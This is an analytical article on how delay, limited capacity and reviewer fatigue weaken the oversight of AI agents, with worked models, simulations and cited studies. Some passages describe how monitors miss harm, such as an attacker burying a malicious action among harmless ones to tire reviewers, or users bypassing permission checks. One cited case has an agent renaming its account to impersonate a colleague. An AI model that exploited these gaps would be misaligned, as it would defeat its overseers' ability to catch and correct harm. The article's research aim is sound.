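A weak overseer can also detect lasting changes better than its performance on single cases suggests. An overseer that gains 0.1 nats per observation has a d of only about 0.45. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would catch just 3% of bad actions when judging them one at a time, but would notice a lasting change after about 92 observations. It could not accumulate evidence this way if the system did its harm in a single action.

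The formula measures delay in observations rather than hours. If each action provides one observation, a faster system triggers the alarm sooner, but still after about 92 bad actions. The overseer usually needs a certain number of hours to decide and act, so a faster system does more in that time.

Shared errors limit the benefit of extra monitors here too. Five equally good monitors with independent errors would cut the delay from 92 observations to 18. By Nagaraj and Lee's formula for monitors with correlated errors, a correlation of 0.5 would leave the delay at 55, and no number of extra monitors could bring it below 46. If none of the monitors can detect the change, they never raise an alarm. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of monitors that count a coding agent's destructive operations without recording their targets. They would miss an agent that performed the same number of operations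 on the main version of the code instead of a scratch copy.

The time between checks also matters. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a trading agent starts drifting towards a risk limit that it will reach in 20 seconds. Each check gives the monitor 0.2 nats of evidence, so it needs about 35 checks to detect the drift at a false-alarm level of one in 1,000. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, detection takes about 3.5 seconds and the response another 0.05 seconds. With one check per second, detection would take about 35 seconds, which is too slow, and with one every 30 seconds it would take over 17 minutes. Nagaraj and Lee emphasise that the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has calibrated the model to a real agent.

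### Harm that can and can't be undone

A late response to reversible harm is still worth making. If a faulty agent overcharges customers by $100 an hour, a response after five hours leaves $500 to refund and a response after ten leaves $1,000. Each hour saved prevents the same amount of harm, provided the late correction doesn't overshoot and make the behaviour swing back and forth. If the harm is irreversible, such as a leaked secret, a late response can't undo it, whether it comes a minute or a year too late, but it can help prevent the next case.

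Whether harm is reversible also depends on what the overseer can restore. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. In one run, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Resetting the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back. A restored agent can also repeat actions that already took effect, including payments.

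Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that no amount of monitoring helps against certain irreversible events. In their model, such events strike at random at a rate λ, and the chance of at least one in a period t is

1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose an agent has permission to make unrecoverable payments and makes a disastrous one every 1,000 days on average. The chance of at least one disastrous payment in a year is 31%. More monitors, more frequent checks and a lower alarm threshold would not change that. Removing the agent's permission to make such payments would reduce the chance to zero, but would also prevent the useful ones.

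The conclusion follows almost directly from two assumptions, that the irreversible step takes no time and that nothing the overseer does while the system is running affects how often it happens. The second assumption is weaker, because an overseer who sees a warning sign an hour beforehand and suspends the agent does prevent the payment. Nagaraj and Lee reply that the overseer learns of the event only when it happens, and by then no response is fast enough. Their reply is convincing for sudden events but much less so for those that build up, since many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied did contain a warning.

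Designers can also make the irreversible step take longer, as banks do when they hold a payment before releasing it. If response times are exponentially distributed, holding each payment for the average response time lets the overseer stop 63% of the bad ones it detects, and holding it three times as long raises that to 95%. Nagaraj and Lee count such holds as prevention instead of monitoring because designers have to build them in before the system runs. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident also treats prevention separately, and one of its lessons is that the controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must each be robust and independent of one another.

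### Approving first or reviewing afterwards

An overseer who approves actions before they happen can't respond too late, but every action has to wait for approval, including the acceptable ones. Reviewing actions afterwards lets the system work at full speed and lets the reviewer see what each action did instead of having to predict it, but harm can occur before the reviewer responds.

A rough calculation shows when the wait is worthwhile. Let b be the base rate of bad actions, D the overseer's detection rate, L the loss from a bad action, and w the cost of making one action wait. If the harm is irreversible once it is done, approval prevents an average loss of bDL per action, while later review prevents bDL × T/(T + Δ). If both take the same amount of reviewing work, approval is the better choice when

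w < bDL × Δ / (T + Δ)

If one action in 1,000 is bad, the overseer detects 90% of bad actions, the delay equals T and waiting costs $1, then approval is worthwhile when a bad action would cost more than about $2,200. If the harm is immediate, this threshold falls to about $1,100.

This assumes that the overseer detects harm equally well in both cases, which may be wrong. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that constant approval requests lead to fatigue, habit and superficial consent. They don't measure the effect, but it could reverse the result. If fatigue cut an approver's detection rate to 30%, approval would prevent 30% of the harm, while an attentive reviewer with a 90% detection rate and a delay equal to T would prevent 45%. If the harm is immediate and irreversible, though, even a tired approver would prevent more of it than a reviewer, who would always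 respond too late.

Shi and DiFranzo recommend that agents ask for approval only before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when the action affects people other than the user. Public documents seldom show whether developers do this. Of the 63 papers and other documents on AI agents that they examined, 37 clearly described records for monitoring what an agent does. Only six made clear where a person or policy could stop the agent, and only two made clear how to recover from a mistake. Some developers may have controls that they don't describe publicly.

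Automated checks could greatly reduce the effort needed to approve actions. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster version of OpenAI's monitor might eventually check actions before agents take them. But weak monitors in OpenAI's experiments performed better with extra computing time, so a check quick enough to run before every action may miss more than a slower one.

Developers can also combine the two approaches by separating reversible work from the step that makes it permanent. A coding agent could work without interruption on a temporary copy, where a reviewer can undo any mistake later, and wait for approval only before changing the main version.

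## How delayed correction can destabilise behaviour

A late response can also destabilise the behaviour the overseer is trying to correct. If agents adjust to enforcement, and the overseer sets enforcement using outdated information about the agents, each side can keep overshooting.

Suppose an online marketplace sets the penalties for its trading agents according to last month's rate of cheating. Few agents cheated last month, so penalties are rare and cheating becomes worthwhile. A month later the marketplace sees the rise in cheating and cracks down. The agents stop cheating, but the crackdown continues for another month because the figures are out of date. When penalties fall, cheating returns. With current figures, the marketplace would ease off as cheating declined, and both penalties and cheating would stabilise.

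A correction that works well without delay can make things worse when it comes late. Suppose an estimate is 10 too high and an overseer subtracts half the error in each round. The error falls to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If each correction instead uses the error from five rounds earlier, the overseer subtracts 5 in each of the first six rounds. The estimate is correct after two rounds but 20 too low after six. It falls to 22.5 too low, then rises to about 46 too high, and the swings keep growing.

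### An equation for the loop

The replicator equation comes from the study of evolution and describes how a strategy spreads through a population. A strategy becomes more common when it gives better results than the alternative, and it spreads faster when its advantage is larger. Change is slow when almost nobody or almost everybody uses the strategy.

A single-author preprint from May 2026 adds an overseer that responds late. It is about institutions such as content moderators and financial supervisors, and its author later turned to AI agents in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026). The preprint's equation is

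x′(t) = x(t)(1 − x(t))[a − C p(x(t − Δ))]

The symbols have these meanings:

- x(t) is the share of agents breaking the rules at time t, and x′(t) is how fast that share is changing.
- a is what an agent gains by breaking the rules.
- C is what punishment costs the agent.
- p(x) is the probability that the overseer punishes a rule-breaker when it believes the share of rule-breakers is x.
- Δ is the delay, so x(t − Δ) is the out-of-date share to which the overseer responds.

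The expression in square brackets is the gain from breaking the rules minus the expected punishment. Rule-breaking spreads when this difference is positive and declines when it is negative.

The probability of punishment follows an S-shaped curve:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x_c)))

Here x_c is the threshold at which the overseer punishes half of all rule-breaking, and k is the sharpness of the response. As rule-breaking spreads, enforcement rises gradually if k is small but jumps abruptly near x_c if k is large.

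### The longest tolerable delay

The longest delay that the system can tolerate follows in four steps.

1. Find the balance point, x*, where rule-breaking neither spreads nor declines. This requires the expected punishment to equal the gain, so C p(x*) = a. The delay doesn't affect where this point lies.

2. Move the share slightly away from balance and call the deviation u. If p′(x*) is the slope of the punishment curve at the balance point, the expression in brackets becomes approximately −C p′(x*) u(t − Δ). For small deviations, x(1 − x) stays close to x*(1 − x*). The deviation therefore follows

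   u′(t) = −b u(t − Δ), where b = C x*(1 − x*) p′(x*)

   The number b measures how strongly enforcement pushes the population back.

3. Look for the borderline case, in which the deviation swings for ever at a constant size. Such a swing has the form u(t) = cos(ωt), where ω is its speed. Putting this into the equation gives

   ω sin(ωt) = b cos(ωt − ωΔ)

4. Make the two sides match. A cosine that runs a quarter of a cycle late is a sine, so the shortest delay that works has ωΔ = π/2, with ω = b. The critical delay is therefore

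   Δc = π / (2b) = π / (2 C x*(1 − x*) p′(x*))

Small swings die away if the delay is shorter than a critical value and grow if it is longer. At the critical delay, the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so it pushes hardest as the population passes through the balance point and carries the population to the other side.

The preprint works through a case with a = 2, C = 7, k = 10 and x_c = 0.72. At balance, the probability of punishment is 2/7, or about 29%. The curve reaches this probability at x* = 0.72 + ln(0.4)/10, or about 0.63, so 63% of agents are breaking the rules. The slope there is k × (2/7) × (5/7), or about 2.04. Multiplying this slope by 7 × x* × (1 − x*) gives b of about 3.34 and a critical delay Δc of about 0.47. In numerical solutions of the full equation, lasting swings also begin at this delay.

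The 0.47 is in the equation's own unit of time, which depends on how quickly agents change strategy. Converting it into hours or days would require measuring that speed in a real population.

### Sharp responses and bounded swings

A sharper response pushes back harder against a small deviation, which leaves less room for delay. The balance condition fixes the probability of punishment at a/C, so the slope at that point is proportional to k. Applying the formula to the worked case with other values of k gives these results:

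| Sharpness, k | Share breaking the rules at balance | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 63% | 0.47 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.25 |

Doubling the sharpness of the overseer's response roughly halves the delay the system can tolerate before it becomes unstable. In this case, a more gradual response also leaves fewer rule-breakers, because the overseer starts punishing well before their share reaches the threshold. It would leave more of them if the gain from breaking the rules were more than half of what a rule-breaker loses by being punished.

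Heavier penalties have a clearer trade-off. Doubling the penalty, C, from 7 to 14 would reduce the share of rule-breakers at balance from 63% to 54%, but would shorten the critical delay from 0.47 to 0.37.

In the simplified equation for u, swings grow without limit once the delay exceeds the critical value. They stay bounded in the full equation because the share of rule-breakers must stay between 0% and 100% and changes more slowly near either end. The preprint also proves that the swings are small just beyond the critical delay and become gradually larger as the delay increases, a pattern called a supercritical Hopf bifurcation. *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays* (2017) reports the same gradual growth in a related model where the delay varies.

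An overseer whose delay is slightly longer than the critical delay would therefore see small, regular swings and might mistake them for ordinary fluctuations. The proof applies only near the critical delay, so it doesn't show how large the swings become at much longer delays.

### A simulation with 240 agents

The equation assumes that all agents are alike and that each can influence all the others. The preprint also reports a simulation without these assumptions. It has 240 agents in six communities of 40, with most links inside a community. Each run lasts 500 steps, and each condition has 50 runs.

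At every step, each agent chooses to obey the rules, bend them or break them. Breaking them brings the largest reward, especially when the agent's neighbours break them too. The overseer computes an alarm level from the average behaviour, giving more weight to agents that are easier to detect. It then sets the chance of punishment based on the alarm level from Δ steps earlier.

The simulation compares three kinds of agent. Fixed agents act at random, with a constant 65% chance of obeying the rules, 27% of bending them and 8% of breaking them. Reactive agents follow a simple rule based on the delayed alarm, their neighbours' behaviour and whether the overseer has just punished them, but they have no memory of earlier steps. Learning agents use Q-learning, a basic method in which each agent keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The table covers 36 situations, and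 the agents try a random action 8% of the time.

A run counts as runaway if the share of rule-breakers exceeds 40% at any point in its second half. In every runaway run, the share averaged no more than 30% over that half, so it did not stay above 40%.

| Delay in steps | Runaway, fixed agents | Runaway, learning agents | Runaway, reactive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 18% | 80% |
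| 8 | 0% | 32% | 96% |
| 14 | 0% | 50% | 96% |
| 20 | 0% | 66% | 96% |

The reactive agents show the effect of delay most clearly. All their runs were stable without delay and 90% were stable at a delay of two steps, but at three steps 62% ran away. When the alarm was low, these agents broke the rules together, and punishment arrived only after it had risen.

The result for fixed agents follows from the design. They ignore enforcement, so it can't improve their behaviour, and delaying it can't destabilise their behaviour. Each of the 240 agents breaks the rules only 8% of the time, so it is practically impossible for more than 40% of them to do so at once.

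The preprint attributes the learning agents' advantage over reactive ones to memory. Their tables retain the effects of past punishment, so they don't exploit every lull. This is plausible, but the learning agents also differ in that they sometimes act at random and each learns from its own experience, which may make them less likely to all change course at once. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of memory from the effect of this lack of coordination.

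Two further tests used learning agents. With a sharpness of 20, the runaway rate rose gradually as the delay lengthened, from 10% with no delay to 30% at six steps, 62% at 20 and 72% at 30. Even without delay, only 46% of runs were stable, as some that did not run away still had smaller swings. The preprint suggests that random choices, the option of merely bending the rules and the scattered network all make the equation's sharp threshold more gradual.

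With the delay fixed at 15 steps, raising the sharpness of the response from 3 to 40 increased the runaway rate from 16% to 64%. The rate had already reached 52% at a sharpness of 10, so the fourfold increase from 10 to 40 added only 12 percentage points.

The last experiment let the overseer learn as well. At a delay of six steps, a Q-learning regulator chose how hard to punish and was rewarded for keeping rule-breaking and enforcement low. It received the same delayed alarm as the ordinary overseer. Runaway fell from 32% of runs (16) to 20% (10), while smaller swings rose from 32% to 40%. The runaway counts are small, and a rough 95% interval for the change extends from a 29-point reduction to a 5-point increase, so the experiment can't establish whether learning helped the overseer.

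The exact rates depend on the definition of runaway. At a delay of 20 steps, the rate for reactive agents is 100% with a cut-off of 30% rule-breakers and 64% with a cut-off of 50%. The three kinds of agent ranked in the same order across these cut-offs and on a more densely connected network. The overseer's alarm measures behaviour without error, whereas the regulator in *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026) can misclassify what it observes.

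### What this implies about more capable systems

Fixed agents, which can't respond to anything, were the least fragile, followed by learning agents and then reactive agents, so the order isn't a ranking by capability. The learning agents are simple table learners that can't plan or predict what the overseer will do next. The simulation contains no AI models and doesn't vary general capability, so its results apply to AI oversight only by analogy.

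The equation suggests that the effect of capability depends on what more capable agents do differently. If they changed strategy twice as fast in response to the same incentives, b would double and the critical delay would halve. If they gained twice as much from breaking the rules, the share of rule-breakers in the worked case would rise from 63% to 75%, but the critical delay would rise only from 0.47 to 0.49.

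An agent that expected a crackdown might stop breaking the rules before it began, which would dampen the swings. It might also save its violations for periods when enforcement is weak. The equation and the simulation leave out both possibilities.

The analogy also requires the overseen system to adapt to enforcement. A deployed AI model resembles a fixed agent if it doesn't learn between tasks and has no information about current enforcement. If its developer retrains it every few months on reports of past behaviour, the model adapts, but with a long delay.

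### Delayed corrections to language models

Itkin later tested delayed correction on six language models. Groups of three agents estimated the answers to quiz-style numerical questions over a series of rounds. A program that had the correct answer suggested a revision to each agent, using the same rule as the example at the start, which subtracts half of an earlier error. Itkin instructed the agents to follow the suggestions and the other agents' estimates, and to ignore outside knowledge.

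With current information, this rule is stable. For a correction based on the error δ rounds earlier, the share of the error subtracted each time has to stay below

2 sin(π / (4δ + 2))

The limit falls from 2 with no delay to 1 with a delay of one round, about 0.62 with two and about 0.28 with five. Subtracting half the error is therefore safe without delay but too strong when the information is five rounds old.

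The language models largely behaved as this calculation predicts. At a delay of five rounds, their estimates swung to both sides of the truth in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Without delay, this happened in at most 4% of runs. The errors also varied more at the longer delay, although for one of the six models that difference could be due to chance. The experiment used only eight questions, and each model answered them three times per condition.

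The program imposed the correction rule, so the experiment shows only that language models can pass on an instability built into the feedback. In a separate study of 400 factual questions, Itkin tested whether ordinary fact-checking creates such an instability. Another copy of the model checked answers that were either current or five rounds old. On one set of questions, 11.8% of responses were wrong with immediate checking and 11.1% with delayed checking. On the other set, both figures were 7.8%.

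Those averages could still hide larger swings, but the agents declined to answer so often that the data can't show whether delay made their errors more or less variable. Itkin also cautions that the earlier preprint's result on bounded swings doesn't apply to this linear model.

### Problems that grow by themselves

In the enforcement equation, a small deviation from balance stays the same size if the overseer leaves enforcement unchanged. An overseer with a long delay can therefore restore stability by responding gently enough. This option is limited when a problem grows by itself, as when a malicious program copies itself.

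Let y be the size of the problem, r its growth rate and K the strength of the correction. If the overseer corrects in proportion to the size it last observed, then

y′(t) = r y(t) − K y(t − Δ)

Without delay, any K greater than r brings the problem under control. A delay creates a conflict, because the correction must be stronger than the growth but weak enough not to cause swings. The longest tolerable delay for a given K is

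Δ = arccos(r/K) / √(K² − r²)

The longest tolerable delay is about 0.60/r when the correction is twice as strong as the growth (K = 2r), and only 0.28/r when it is five times as strong. As K falls towards r, the tolerable delay rises towards 1/r but never reaches it. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) proves that no value of K can stabilise the process once the delay reaches 1/r.

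Control engineers know the same limit from industrial processes. Simple proportional correction can work only if rΔ, the growth rate times the delay, is less than 1, so doubling the growth rate halves the tolerable delay. Hwang and Hwang derive this limit by another method in *On Stabilization of First-Order Plus Dead-Time Unstable Processes Using PID Controllers* and note that several earlier researchers had already found it.

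For example, if a problem doubles every 24 hours, r is about 0.69 per day and the limit on the delay is about 35 hours. If the correction is twice as strong as the growth, the limit is about 21 hours. For a problem that doubles every 12 hours, these limits fall to about 17 and 10 hours. A correction delayed by less than the limit eventually brings the problem under control, but doesn't undo the harm done before it takes effect.

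A better method of correction can tolerate a longer delay. Hwang and Hwang show that responding to the problem's rate of change as well as its size can raise the limit on rΔ from 1 to nearly 2. According to *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018), no linear controller with fixed settings can tolerate delays longer than 2/r if it must work for every delay up to the maximum.

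An overseer that knows the delay exactly can also correct for the state it expects when the correction arrives. Kunisch and Rodrigues do this by combining a prediction with an estimate of the current state. The approach depends on a good model of the process, because an error in the estimate grows along with the problem and is e^(rΔ) times as large by the time the correction arrives. That is about 2.7 times when rΔ is 1 and 20 times when it is 3. An overseer that doesn't understand a more capable system may have trouble making such predictions.

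The distribution of a delay, as well as its average length, can affect stability. In *Same Mean Lag, Different Stability*, Omelchenko (2026) compares continuous changes with regular partial updates when two sides keep adapting to each other, as attackers and defenders do in computer security. In a test case with the same average delay and strength of interaction, swings died away under continuous change but grew under regular updates. An overseer who collects fixes into a monthly release could therefore cause instability that the average delay wouldn't predict.

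### When delay doesn't destabilise

Delay isn't always destabilising, even in replicator models. *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay* examines two kinds of delay in a game with two strategies. With a biological delay, where offspring appear some time after their parents have played, the balance between the strategies remains stable however long the delay is.

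A delay can also move the balance point without causing swings. *Small time delay approximation in replicator dynamics* (2023) finds that this happens when the two strategies have different delays. If agents felt the gain from breaking a rule immediately and the punishment much later, rule-breaking might settle at a different level. The enforcement equation can't show this, because its balance point doesn't depend on the delay.

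Overshooting also requires a correction that can go too far. Itkin considers an error that can't fall below zero, such as the number of false claims in a document. If no new false claims appear, delayed correction reduces the number to zero, where it stays. If new ones keep appearing, the number can swing up and down, because checking eases off after a quiet period and responds late to the next batch.

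An overseer can also break the feedback loop by keeping enforcement constant. In the worked case, a constant 30% chance of punishment would make rule-breaking unprofitable and drive it towards zero, whatever the delay. Under the responsive overseer, the chance of punishment at the balance point is almost as high, about 29%, but 63% of agents still break the rules because enforcement weakens whenever their number falls. Constant enforcement requires more checking when violations are rare, since even an overseer who recognised every violation on inspection would have to keep inspecting about 30% of all activity once almost everyone obeyed.

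## How many cases an overseer can handle

An overseer who inspects a constant 30% of all activity has to inspect ten times as many cases when activity grows tenfold. If activity keeps growing, there will eventually be more cases than the overseer can handle. Two limits can apply: review capacity, the number of cases an overseer can examine in a given time, and action capacity, the number the overseer can stop or repair.

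Suppose a bank's fraud team can read 200 alerts a day but can phone only 20 customers to confirm a fraud and reverse the payment. If 40 of the alerts are real, 20 frauds go uncorrected even though someone has read and understood every alert. Hiring more people to read alerts would uncover more frauds without reversing any more payments. Overseers of AI agents are often limited by how much damage they can repair, because one command may stop an agent but restoring the records it deleted can take days.

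### Why demand can rise while errors fall

In the earlier example, a system takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its overseer raises about 109 alerts. Imagine a more capable successor whose actions are harmful only a fifth as often. Because it works better, people give it ten times as much to do. It takes 100,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, and an equally accurate overseer raises about 1,018 alerts. There are twice as many harmful actions and about nine times as many alerts, even though each action is less likely to be harmful.

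The number of alerts grows so much because acceptable actions trigger almost all of them, and a better system takes more of those actions. To keep the total at 109 alerts, the overseer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09% without missing any more harmful actions.

Use of AI agents is growing. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on the code-hosting site GitHub has more than doubled since late 2025. This doesn't measure how much review the agents need, but many systems still depend heavily on people. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

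A better system can also reduce the demand for human review, if it or its overseer can tell which cases are safe to leave alone. General accuracy is a poor guide to how well they can do this. Wang and colleagues describe two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 cases a day, the difference is 96 reviews a day.

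### How a backlog becomes delay

An overseer with too many cases can skip some or let them wait. If they wait, the capacity limit turns into delay.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random, and review times follow the exponential pattern used earlier for delays. As long as the reviewer works faster than cases arrive,

mean time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

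This time includes both the wait and the review. For a reviewer who handles 12 cases an hour, the formula gives:

| Arrivals per hour | Mean time in the system | Average number of unfinished cases | Harm stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 5 | 50% |
| 11.5 | 2 hours | 23 | 20% |
| 12 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero |

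The last column uses the earlier formula for the race between harm and response, assuming that harm takes 30 minutes on average and that the queue is the only source of delay. A 15% rise in arrivals, from 10 to 11.5 an hour, cuts the share of harm stopped from half to a fifth.

At 10 arrivals an hour, the average case waits for 25 of the 30 minutes, and the review takes the other five. Cases wait because they arrive in clusters, and the reviewer can't use the idle time between clusters to review cases that haven't arrived yet. At 15 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by three cases an hour on average. After an eight-hour day, a new case joins a queue of about 24 and waits about two hours.

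When cases arrive almost as fast as a reviewer can handle them, small changes can greatly shorten the delay. At 11.5 arrivals an hour, cutting the average review from 5 minutes to 4.5 would reduce the mean time from two hours to 33 minutes. Keeping reviews at 5 minutes but adding a second reviewer to the same queue would reduce it to about six and a half minutes. But a reviewer can also save half a minute by reading less carefully, which would shorten the delay while letting more bad work through, so anyone who measures the delay should also measure the detection rate.

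### One person and many agents

Researchers have asked how many robots one person can manage since long before AI agents existed. A common estimate, called fan-out, depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to it. Then

number of robots = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

If each robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one operator can manage five. While the operator attends to one, the other four work alone. If better robots could work alone for an hour, the number would rise to 13.

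This assumes that the robots need attention one after another. If both times follow exponential distributions, several robots sometimes need the operator at once, and each of the five waits about six minutes. The five then get about as much done as four robots that never have to wait. Later versions of the estimate include this waiting time.

An AI agent may be able to keep working while it waits for an overseer's answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models many agents sharing one person who is available only some of the time. An agent with an unanswered question continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and it can keep searching existing records. If it finds the answer before the person replies, it withdraws the question. In this model, waiting delays less work, and the person has fewer questions to answer.

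Fan-out is a better measure of how many robots a person can keep busy than of how many a person can oversee. A stuck robot usually stops making progress, which the operator can see. An AI agent with a mistaken plan may keep producing plausible work, so its neglect time looks long because nobody has noticed the mistake. Fan-out is therefore closer to an upper limit on how many agents one overseer can handle.

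### Which improvement stops the most harm

Return to the system with 10 harmful actions a day. Its overseer flags nine of them among about 109 alerts. Suppose the overseer has time to review 50 alerts, chosen at random, recognises every harmful action among them, and responds in time to half. Then

harmful actions stopped = 9 × (50/109) × 1/2 ≈ 2.1

About eight of the ten harmful actions do their damage, although the overseer has a 90% detection rate. The table compares single improvements for this overseer and for one who can review 120 alerts a day:

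| Change | Stopped with 50 reviews a day | Stopped with 120 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Detection rate rises from 90% to 99% | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Average delay halves | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| False-alarm rate halves | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Review capacity doubles | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The average delay was equal to the time the harm takes, so halving the delay raises the share of cases stopped in time from a half to two-thirds.

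With 50 reviews a day, the bottleneck is review capacity. Better detection hardly helps, because the overseer already gets more alerts than they can read. Cutting false alarms helps almost as much as doubling capacity, because both raise the share of alerts that get read. With 120 reviews a day, the overseer reads every alert, so neither cutting false alarms nor doubling capacity helps, and the delay becomes the bottleneck.

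When two improvements relieve the same bottleneck, their combined gain is less than the sum of their separate gains. Halving the false-alarm rate and doubling capacity from 50 to 100 would stop 4.5 harmful actions, hardly more than doubling capacity alone. Doubling capacity and halving the delay would stop 5.5. If the overseer could act on only two cases a day, none of these changes would raise the number stopped above two.

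The best investment also depends on what each change costs, which the calculation leaves out. Even without any of these improvements, an overseer short of time could do better by choosing which alerts to read instead of picking them at random.

### A reviewer who tires

So far we have assumed that a reviewer is as careful with the fiftieth case of the day as with the first. Turan (2026) dropped this assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity* and found that sending a person more cases could make a system less safe.

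Turan, an independent researcher, built a guard for coding agents. It gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically. The guard escalates all others, holding them until a person approves or rejects them.

Turan tested the guard on 125 actions, such as installing a software package or deploying to a test server, and labelled them by hand. By these labels, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. The last two groups count as dangerous and make up two-thirds of the actions, a far higher share than in an ordinary coding session. Turan chose hard cases, including 23 disguised or adversarial ones.

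In these cases, the guard could keep every dangerous action from running automatically only by escalating practically every safe one too. A more capable scoring model did only slightly better. Turan set penalties of 50 for automatically allowing an action that should have been blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for a needless escalation. With those penalties and a reviewer who never tires, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. A less extreme penalty ratio would have favoured fewer escalations.

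The right answer is also not always clear. Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles. The model labeled 45 of them safe in its cautious role and 87 in its pragmatic role. Agreement among the three roles was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less often.

For the tiring reviewer, Turan used this formula:

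r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, C is the number a reviewer can do before tiring, and r is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action. When C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, r drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan simulated the guard and reviewer together at different thresholds and compared the best escalation rate with escalating everything:

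| Reviews before tiring | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at the best share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the overseer can do 25 reviews before tiring, the best policy lets through about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions. Escalating everything adds 45 reviews, which raises the number let through to about 47.

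Review makes a dangerous action less likely to go ahead, because even an exhausted reviewer stops 20% of dangerous actions, while an action that runs automatically is never stopped. But each review also tires the reviewer. As the guard lowers its threshold, it escalates more and more safe actions, and reviewing them makes the reviewer more likely to miss the next dangerous one.

The result therefore depends on the guard having some ability to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. If it escalated actions at random, the best policy in this model would be to escalate everything, because each additional review would have some chance of catching a dangerous action. A weak guard can justify fewer reviews only if the actions it doesn't escalate are mostly safe.

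Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, choosing the number of reviews before tiring, the two-point decline and the 20% floor. Turan acknowledges that the central result follows from the assumed decline and that the idea that reviewers tire comes from earlier research. Because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, Turan claims only the general shape of the result.

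The model also has a single reviewer who never recovers from fatigue. If the 125 actions were split evenly among five reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, none of them would tire and no dangerous action would get through. So the simulation supports giving each reviewer fewer cases, which an employer can do by escalating fewer actions or hiring more reviewers.

An attacker could exploit a tiring reviewer by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions exhausted the reviewer quickly, and the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that escalated 26% of routine actions, the attack didn't succeed until after about 100 harmless actions. After about 250, it succeeded roughly 80% of the time against this guard too. The simulation assumes that the guard always escalates the malicious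 action. In practice, a guard that escalates less might let it run without review.

### What people do with approval requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how real reviewers behave. In it, 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in a test environment, knowing that they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one of the agent's permission requests to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed.

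The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. This rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This agrees with Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse as they tire. But Turan's reviewer starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, while Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on. Fatigue can therefore explain only a small part of their failures.

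If the overseer in the 10,000-action example recognised only 13.6% of the harmful actions they reviewed, the number stopped would fall from 2.1 a day to about 0.3. This estimate may be too low, because people might look harder at a case that a monitor has flagged.

The experiment has other weaknesses as evidence about oversight. Anthropic commissioned it and used the results to promote its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If people who approve requests quickly also get through more of them, some of the decline may be due to a change in who was still being tested rather than to tiredness. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands.

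Approval rates from everyday use are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and the August article reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they scrutinise plans more closely, though plans may also need changing more often than single commands do.

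Many users deal with the volume of permission requests by turning them off. According to the August article, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers another Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent proceed without any approval in about 20% of sessions and grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

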